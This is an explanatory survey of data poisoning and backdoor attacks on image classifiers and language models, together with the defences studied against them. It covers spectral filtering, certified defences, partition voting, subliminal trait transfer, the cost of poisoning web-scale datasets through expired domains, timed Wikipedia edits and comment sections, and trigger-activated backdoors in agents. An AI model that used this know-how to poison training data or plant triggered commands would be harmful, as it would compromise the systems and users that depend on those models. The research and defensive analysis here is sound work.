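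A tailored attack on an image classifier still takes much less computation than defending against one. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a single adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues took ten attack steps for each of 500 million training samples, or 5 billion steps in all, and their network still failed on about a quarter of the attacked images. The defender trains the network once for all future images, while an attacker must repeat the computation for each one. But an attacker who needs only a few successes can easily do this.

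Attackers also seem to have the advantage against language models. Zimmerli and colleagues summarise research which found that larger language models are more accurate on ordinary tasks but not consistently harder to attack. For a model of a given size, additional computation currently helps attackers more than defenders. The same research found that defensive effort is more effective in larger models, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but only if developers devote computation to defence itself.

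## Can cleaning the training data stop poisoning?

Developers can remove suspicious examples from a training set before training, which researchers call *data sanitization*. This works best against accidental errors. Labellers' mistakes do not depend on the filter, so a filter that catches 90% of them in a trial will probably catch about 90% of them later. An attacker, however, can study the filter and submit only examples that pass it, in which case the trial result does not predict how much poison gets through.

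Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that natural errors usually arise independently, which makes each one stand out, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned examples. The effect of coordination is easiest to see in estimating an average, the simplest kind of learning.

### Poison in one dimension and in ten thousand

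The statistician Peter Huber described contaminated data as a mixture:

$$P=(1-\epsilon)X+\epsilon N$$

Here $X$ is the distribution of the clean data, $N$ is any distribution the attacker chooses, and $\epsilon$ is the share of the data that is poisoned, not the size of a change to an input. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) also uses a stronger version, in which the attacker inspects the clean sample and then replaces a share $\epsilon$ of it.

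Suppose the clean data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of the data are poison. If the attacker sets every poisoned value to 1,000, the mean of the whole set rises to 10, but the median rises only to about 0.013. Using a million instead would not move the median any further, because it depends on how many values lie above it, not how far above they lie.

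Even the median has some error that collecting more data does not remove. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why using two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. An attacker can poison each distribution differently so that the two resulting mixtures are identical, and nobody who sees only the mixture can tell which mean is the true one.

Most training examples consist of many numbers, and the median loses its advantage on such data. Suppose each clean example has 10,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Its distance from the centre is close to $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. The attacker again controls 1% of the data and sets every coordinate of every poisoned example to 1, which is one standard deviation from the mean. Each poisoned example is then exactly 100 from the centre. A filter that checks examples one at a time for unusual distances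 or values would not flag any of them.

Together, the poisoned points raise the mean of each coordinate by only 0.01, but across all 10,000 coordinates the total shift has length $0.01\times100=1$. Taking the median of each coordinate instead is slightly worse here, since each median moves by about 0.013, for a total shift of 1.27.

The coordination that causes the damage also makes it detectable. Let $v$ be the direction in which all coordinates increase equally. Measured along $v$, clean examples have mean 0 and variance 1, as they do along any other direction, while every poisoned example lies at 100. The variance of the mixture along $v$ is

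$$0.99\times1+0.01\times0.99\times100^2\approx100$$

A filter can find this direction without any information from the attacker. It computes the top eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance. Along that direction, the poisoned examples are 100 standard deviations from where clean data should be. Filters of this kind are called *spectral*.

### What robust statistics guarantees

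The same argument covers every way of placing the poison. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data moves the mean by $\delta$ along some direction, the poisoned examples must lie $\delta/\epsilon$ away along that direction on average. They therefore add at least

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the variance there. With 1% poison, a shift of 1 adds 100. An attacker who settles for a shift of 0.1 adds 1, which still doubles the variance. A shift of 0.02 adds only 0.04, and ordinary sampling error could hide that.

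The filter repeatedly looks for a direction with more variance than clean data should have, then removes or down-weights the examples that lie furthest out in that direction. It loses some clean examples too, but Diakonikolas and Kane show how to make it remove more poison than clean data. When no direction has excess variance, the mean of the remaining data is close to the true mean. Some poison may remain. If the attacker scatters the poisoned examples in random directions, they can be impossible to tell from clean ones, but then their effects on the mean largely cancel.

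Statisticians already had methods that resist poison in many dimensions, such as combining the medians along very many directions, but their computing time grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced one of the first fast methods whose error depends on the share of poison, $\epsilon$, and not on the number of coordinates. If the clean data have variance 1 in every direction and no more extreme values than a normal distribution, the error is at most a constant times $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, which is about 0.02 for 1% poison, ignoring the constant. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$, the bound is a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about $0.1\sigma$ for 1% poison, again ignoring the constant.

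These guarantees depend on assumptions about the clean data, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 1% of genuine examples are rare cases far from all the rest. An attacker could have produced the same 1%, so no calculation on the data can establish whether they are genuine. The spectral filter also requires a rough estimate of how much clean data vary. In photographs, overall brightness varies far more than most other patterns do, and poison in such a direction is harder to detect because it adds comparatively little to an already large variance. Finally, the stronger of the two guarantees needs a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. In the example this is 100 million, again leaving out the constant, although far fewer would be enough to detect an attack that crude.

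Each step of training a classifier adjusts the weights according to the average gradient over the examples. *Sever* (2018) applies robust filtering to these gradients. If the gradients of the clean examples do not vary too much, the procedure ends at a model whose average gradient on clean data is small, with an upper bound that again grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A small gradient usually means a nearly optimal model for a linear classifier with a standard loss, but it is a weaker assurance for a neural network, because the gradient can also be close to zero at a poor solution.

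### Certified filters and the attacks that defeated them

A defender can also try to put a limit on the damage to a particular classifier, instead of estimating an average well. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) does this for support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier. The attacker sees all the clean data, knows the defence, and adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean ones. The defender discards every example outside a permitted region $\mathcal{F}$ and trains on the rest. The region contains the examples that are close enough to the average of their class, both in overall distance and along the line between the two class averages.

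For any choice of weights $\theta$, consider

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)$$

where $S$ is the clean training set and $n$ its size. The first term is the average loss on clean data. The second is the most that poison inside the permitted region could add. The defender's training procedure picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. Since it could have picked $\theta$, the total loss of the weights it does pick is at most $U(\theta)$, whatever the attacker adds. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean part is no higher than that. Finding a single $\theta$ with a low $U(\theta)$ therefore certifies the defence. If the clean loss is 0.03 and no permitted example has a loss above 0.2, then poison equal to 30% of the clean data cannot push the clean training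 loss above 0.09.

The certificate is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the training data and that the filter keeps the clean examples that matter. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a developer facing a real attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to assess defences at the design stage.

They tested the filter on four tasks with two labels each: telling handwritten ones from sevens, dogs from fish, spam from ordinary e-mail (the Enron collection) and favourable from unfavourable reviews (IMDB). The same three researchers (Koh and colleagues) later attacked all four tasks with stronger methods, against five common filters. Two of the filters measured distances from class averages, as before. The others removed examples that were far from their nearest neighbours, that a first model fitted badly,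 or that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The table gives error rates in per cent and the amount of poison as a percentage of the number of clean examples.

| Task | Error without poison | Poison added | Filter | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | 1 | 30 | True class averages | At most 4 (certified limit 7) |
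| Ones and sevens | 1 | 30 | Averages of the poisoned data | 40 |
| Ones and sevens | 1 | 3 | Five common filters | Almost unchanged |
| Dogs and fish | 1 | 30 | True class averages | At most 4 (certified limit 10) |
| Dogs and fish | 1 | 30 | Averages of the poisoned data | 22 |
| Dogs and fish | 1 | 3 | Five common filters | 8 |
| Enron spam | 3 | 3 | Five common filters | 24 |
| IMDB reviews | 12 | 3 | True class averages | 23 |
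| IMDB reviews | 12 | 3 | Five common filters | 29 |

The two image tasks were safe as long as the filter used the true class averages. A real defender has to estimate these averages from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could move the averages, and the permitted region with them, far enough to admit examples that were much more harmful. With 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks.

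The text tasks were vulnerable even to small amounts of poison. The review classifier uses counts of 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, and its two class averages lie close together, so an attacker can move an example in many directions without leaving the permitted region. The attack that raised the error to 23% got past a filter that used the true averages, so better estimates of the averages would not have stopped it.

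Coordination also defeated the neighbour-based filter. A poisoned example with several others close to it is not far from its nearest neighbours, even when the whole group is far from the clean data. Koh and colleagues proved that hiding poison this way need not weaken the attack. For support vector machines and a fixed permitted region of a suitable shape, copies of just two poisoned examples can do as much damage as an equal number of varied ones. Poison also doesn't have to fit the trained model badly. The researchers first looked for a model that does poorly on the test data but fits most of the clean training data, then chose poison that agrees with that model. Training moves the model towards the poison before the defender looks for badly fitted examples.

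Older attacks failed against these filters because the people who designed the attacks had not considered that a defender might filter the training data. A developer who tested a filter only against those attacks would have thought it effective.

The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender trained in a way the attacker had not expected, removing badly fitted examples reduced the damage considerably, but the attacks remained effective against the other filters. The poisoned reviews and e-mails were also lists of word counts that did not have to match any readable text, so a person might have noticed them, although the filters exist because there are too many examples for people to read. A stronger penalty on large weights, a common way to help a model generalise, tended to make the attacks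 more harmful when the defender filtered by distance.

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector of unrealistic examples would solve the problem. They note that for some distributions, including high-dimensional Gaussians, an attacker can distort averages even if the defender has a perfect model of the clean data. In the 10,000-coordinate case, each poisoned example is about as probable under the clean distribution as a typical clean one, so a defence has to examine the data as a whole.

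### Why backdoors pass quality checks

These attacks all aim to raise the overall error, so a developer with some trustworthy test data would notice that the model is bad, though perhaps not why. The same test would miss a backdoor, because clean test images do not contain the trigger. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate puts an upper bound on the average loss on ordinary data. A backdoor barely changes that loss, so a model can have a valid certificate and still contain a working backdoor.

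Checking labels may not help either. A person checking the marked stop signs in Gu and colleagues' backdoor experiment would have seen that their labels were false. But as Koh and colleagues explain, a backdoor attacker can add the mark to examples that already belong to the target class. A speed-limit sign with a sticker on it, labelled as a speed limit, is a correct example. If the sticker appears only on speed-limit signs, it becomes a spurious feature that the model may learn to treat as evidence of a speed limit, and the model may then mistake a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign. Researchers call poisoning *clean-label* when an expert would judge the labels correct. It is also an option for an attacker who can only upload images for someone else to label.

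Backdoors require less of the attacker in other ways. Koh and colleagues describe attackers who did not know which model the defender would train, and one who did not know the training set. An attacker may need only about 50 poisoned examples to make a model misclassify a single test image.

The statistical methods are weaker here too, because they are designed to find poison that moves an average. With the same 10,000 coordinates, an attacker could take 1% of otherwise ordinary examples and raise the same 25 coordinates by 1 in each, as a small mark on an image might. The mean would move by only 0.05, and the variance along the direction of the mark would rise from 1 to about 1.25, compared with 100 in the earlier example. This poison hardly affects an estimate of the mean, but a classifier can still learn the mark if it always comes with the same label.

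Developers can instead compare new data with a small collection they trust. Koh and colleagues describe a defence that adds one example at a time to such a collection, retrains, and rejects the example if the model changes too much. This is likely to miss poison that works through the combined effect of many examples. Any defence of this kind also depends on the trusted collection being clean, and the people who compiled it are most likely to have missed poison that is correctly labelled.

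### Voting over separate parts of the data

A developer can also leave the poison in and limit how much of the model it can influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. All $k$ models then vote on how to classify an image. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or deleting an example changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

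Suppose nine models classify a sign, and seven vote "stop" and two "speed limit". Changing two training examples can turn at most two votes, which leaves "stop" ahead by five to four. Changing three could reverse the result. In general, if $n_1$ models vote for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. (The full theorem subtracts one more vote from the gap if a tie would go to the runner-up.) Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

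The proof holds whatever the poison looks like and however the clean data is distributed. It also applies when a developer has only the possibly poisoned training set. The developer can count the votes to find the margin, and if the attacker made no more changes than the margin allows, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the poison.

This guarantee extends to backdoors if adding the trigger to an image does not by itself fool models trained on clean data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The vote on an image with the trigger is then as well protected as any other. If the trigger does fool those models, it works as an adversarial example, and the vote reproduces their mistake.

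The protection lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's measurements. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of a single model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes tolerated for half the images |
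|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on only 20 examples is right half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models is accurate. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into 50 parts gives each model 1,000 images, and the vote is 70.2% accurate. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all 50,000 images scored 95.1% in tests by Kireev and colleagues, though part of that difference comes from the more modern network. In return for the lower accuracy, the certificate covers nine changes to the training set for half the test images, whereas poisoning at the 3% level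 that Koh and colleagues used would involve 1,500 images.

Using more parts does not necessarily give more protection. It raises the number of votes an attacker must change, but on the road signs and CIFAR-10 it weakened the models so much that the margins shrank.

Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general image features from the whole training set without labels, and needs only the labels in its own part for the final step. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and half the test images were safe against 392 false labels. With 400 parts, the vote on road signs was 95.8% accurate, and half the test images were safe against 176 false labels. This version assumes all the images are genuine, so it does not cover an attacker who adds images or puts marks on them.

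*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method, but the voting itself may have little room for improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both versions are within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the models they combine learn from as few examples as possible. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that can learn from less data, as in the experiments with false labels.

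### Training data that reveal nothing

Developers of language models also screen their training data, often using another model to look for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass this kind of safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned. Screening by content is also harder when one language model writes the training data for another, because the first model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait.

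Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their basic experiment. The teacher is an ordinary language model given a standing instruction such as "You love cats." The researchers ask it to produce something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers, and delete any output that refers to the trait. They then train the student, a fresh copy of the original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often its answers express the trait.

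The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that one such student answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Later researchers found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

A filter that reads each example cannot remove the trait here, because the numbers contain no mention of cats. Robust statistics and voting also fail in principle, because both require most of the data to be clean, and in this experiment every example comes from the teacher. If nine models each train on a ninth of the teacher's output, all nine may acquire the trait, in which case voting would not remove it.

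It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond these experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI does not publish how its training service works, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The teacher and student in the basic experiment are also copies of the same model, so the experiment gives no reason to think that numbers from an unrelated model, posted on the web by a stranger, would have the same influence. A liking for cats is harmless, but a developer whose teacher model had a worse trait would have reason to worry that it might spread the same way.

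*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's output can also make related traits more likely in the student, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's own trait after training may miss them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, which are scored by a second model with a hidden trait. The trait can still reach the student through the scores alone, so a content filter has no text from the second model to check.

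## Does a larger training set dilute poison in language models?

A developer who cannot find the poison in a training set might hope to dilute it with more clean data. If an attacker can place only a fixed number of documents on the web, each added clean document makes the poisoned share smaller. Dilution works for an average, because $k$ poisoned examples among $n$ move the mean by an amount proportional to $k/n$, so ten times as much data cuts the damage to about a tenth. Large language models can train on trillions of *tokens* (words and word fragments), so a few hundred poisoned documents look negligible.

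A backdoor need not follow this rule. Suppose a program learns by counting what comes after a certain rare phrase. If the phrase occurs in 250 poisoned documents and nowhere else, and gibberish follows it every time, the program's estimate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{gibberish}\mid\text{phrase})=\frac{250}{250}=1$$

whether the rest of the training set holds a million documents or a billion. Clean documents lack the phrase, so they never enter the fraction. Language models do not learn by simple counting, though, and they might fail to pick up such a rare pattern at all. Only experiments can settle whether dilution protects them.

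### What an outsider can change

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten image collections and of Wikipedia an outsider could alter. Large image collections are often too costly or legally awkward to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

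The researchers bought six expired domains from each collection, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether so little poison would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP-type model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials, even though the captions stayed the same.

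Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on official copies made on a known schedule. An attacker can time a malicious edit so that it enters a copy before a volunteer reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without editing any articles themselves, that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a copy. The median for other languages was 8.2%. Account bans and limits on editing would reduce these figures in practice. The researchers also searched two image collections for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none.

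Maintainers of six collections have since published a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack but also rejects much harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. The researchers also notified Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy until moderators had dealt with recent edits. Neither the hashes nor the Wikipedia measures protect a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

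### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier work on language models measured an attacker's effort by the share of training data poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, usually poisoning 0.1% of the tokens. At that rate, an attacker would have to poison a billion tokens in a trillion-token training set. If an attack's success depends on the share poisoned, models become safer as their training sets grow.

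In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of each size normally got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

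The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training across model sizes, once a model had been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents.

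The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack needed a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

Model size and training data grew together in this comparison, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the effect of dilution. To separate model size from the amount of data, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well.

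They tested dilution over a wider range by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The poison here taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate, the share of such requests that the model answered. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

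$$\text{success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of one half takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little, but any good fit has to show this weak dependence on $n$.

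How poison is spread through the training data has some effect on whether an attack succeeds. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. For the same number of poisoned examples seen, the attack had similar success whether they made up 0.1% of the data, 5%, or a share in between. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. A model updates its weights after each batch, so the number of updates that include poison may also matter. If an attacker posts documents on the web and doesn't control how they are batched, two would rarely fall into the same batch.

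### From a web page to the training set

All these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. On the web, a poisoned document would first have to get past the programs that collect pages, extract their text and discard the bad ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely text posted in public comment sections is to get through. They replaced existing comments in archived pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the altered pages through an open data-cleaning process.

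Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comment sections. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is the product:

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

If 0.13% of pages get through, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 through. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

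The filters removed most of the inserted text, largely because they discard most pages. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% after the comments were replaced. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment on an otherwise good page has little effect. Text in automated advertisements would not get through at all, because the page text that crawlers save does not include it.

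The estimate does not apply directly to the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, which averaged 1,680 tokens and were partly gibberish. The inserted comments were readable questions and answers of about 38 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false claims in poison meant to change a model's opinions. Gibberish attacks, which have the best evidence that a small, constant number of documents is enough, are therefore among the easier ones to remove. The 3.4% figure may also be too high, since some sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not show, and the filters of large AI companies may differ from the open ones.

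### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean data after the poison differs from mixing the two together, because the model has already learned the backdoor and every later update can weaken it. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text only, the backdoor faded slowly. Models that had all reached a nearly perfect attack success rate lost it at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, putting all the poison at the start and following it with enough clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

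Examples of the opposite behaviour worked much faster. One backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, and training on 100 German questions with English answers cut its success rate to below 30%. Similar training cut the success rate almost to zero in Pythia. The researchers did not need the trigger, but they knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer who did not suspect a backdoor would not know this.

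Ordinary post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, does target some behaviours. Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through clean post-training for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four planted behaviours survived at least partly: producing gibberish, repeating the confidential text in a prompt, and preferring one product or false claim over another. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. This may be because safety training is meant to remove it, or because the models were weak and often produced incoherent text when the trigger accompanied a harmful request. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poison.

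Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. They did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training, so their results do not establish that the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

### A backdoor that survives in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the effect of pretraining poison on a finished agent, a model that can act on a computer as well as write text. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The poison was meant to make the models issue a command of the attacker's choice whenever a trigger appeared. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: worked examples, safety preferences, and automatically scored command-line tasks.

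One trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the model's input. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the researchers sampled 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if any contained the command. They also reported how often a single response contained it. The table gives both rates as percentages, measured after all post-training and averaged over three training runs.

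| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text: any of 32 responses | Ordinary text: single response | Rare string: any of 32 responses | Rare string: single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The any-of-32 rate is the relevant measure when an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. The single-response rate, which is closer to the risk in one request, is still about one half for the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

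The gap between the two rates also gives some information about the backdoor. If every response to every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, at least one of 32 would contain it for

$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx44\%$$

of prompts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the rare string must work fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest. A short test with the trigger could easily miss them.

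Tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they also did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks, and no poisoned model issued the attacker's command on the standard test set.

Hu and colleagues chose FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, for its high quality, but the good surrounding data evidently did not neutralise the poison. They added the poison after the filtering, so the result does not show whether FineWeb's filters would have removed it. It might be hard to filter, because the more effective of the two kinds of poison read like ordinary documents. The other kind, which imitated conversations with an assistant, never exceeded 3.2% on the any-of-32 measure after post-training.

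All three sizes trained on the same amount of data with the same amount of poison, so the rising success rates are evidence about model size rather than dilution. The amount of poison was also large, at roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers tried smaller amounts in a series of single runs, many of them with more training data for the larger models. With 250 documents, the attack had a success rate of 0% after post-training in every run. Results for the rare string with 50,000 documents varied widely:

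| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share (%) | Success in any of 32 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025 | 20.8 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The last figure should have been the highest if only the number of poisoned documents mattered and larger models were easier to poison, and the first should have been the highest if only the poisoned share mattered. Chance may explain the pattern, because repeated runs varied widely. At 0.1% poison, the three 4-billion-parameter models scored between 3.8% and 20.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents scored 1.4%. These runs leave open whether dilution weakens a backdoor that has to survive post-training, but they show that 250 poisoned documents are not a universal threshold.

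The effect of model size is also less settled than the main results suggest. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with the same 0.1% share of text favouring one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the poison raised the preference for that company by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest, the opposite of the trend for agents. The planted behaviours were very different, though, and the company preference had no trigger.

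Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable. That is a guess, because the results from small models show two opposite trends. The behaviours in all these studies are also simple: gibberish, a change of language, a fixed preference or a fixed command. Nobody has shown that a few hundred web documents can teach a model a behaviour that requires judgement, such as adding a subtle flaw suited to each program it writes. That may well take more examples.

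### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the results so far, clean data has at best weakened the poison and often made no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data makes the poison work. Their simplest example uses a small network that already recognises handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the figure was 60.5%.

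On their own, the poisoned images fit two rules, "a digit from 0 to 4 is a seven" and "anything with the patch is a seven". Clean images of the digits 0 to 4 contradict the first rule but not the second. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits did not have this effect, and the figure fell to 6.2%.

Language models behaved similarly in an experiment on subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated text. The teacher model, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained a certain first name. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the instruction, in reply to requests with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when the first name appeared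 and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain it with a small regression model. The student can attribute German to the task (continuing a list of numbers) or to the trigger (the name). Let $u$ and $v$ be the weights it gives to the two. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

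The first term asks task and trigger together to account for the trait in the poisoned examples. In the second, clean examples push the task weight towards zero, because they contain the task without the trait. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists changing each weight, with $a$ much smaller than $c$ because the task is a far more prominent feature than one name. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

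$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

Here $v$ is how strongly the trait appears in an ordinary conversation that mentions the name. The researchers chose $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, $v$ is about 0.03 when there are no clean examples and 0.76 when there are 100,000. However much clean data the developer adds, $v$ cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment.

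The formula assumes that the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones in everything except the trigger and the trait. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate of German back to 0%. The formula also predicts that poison alone should never have much effect, but Gemma 3 4B learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

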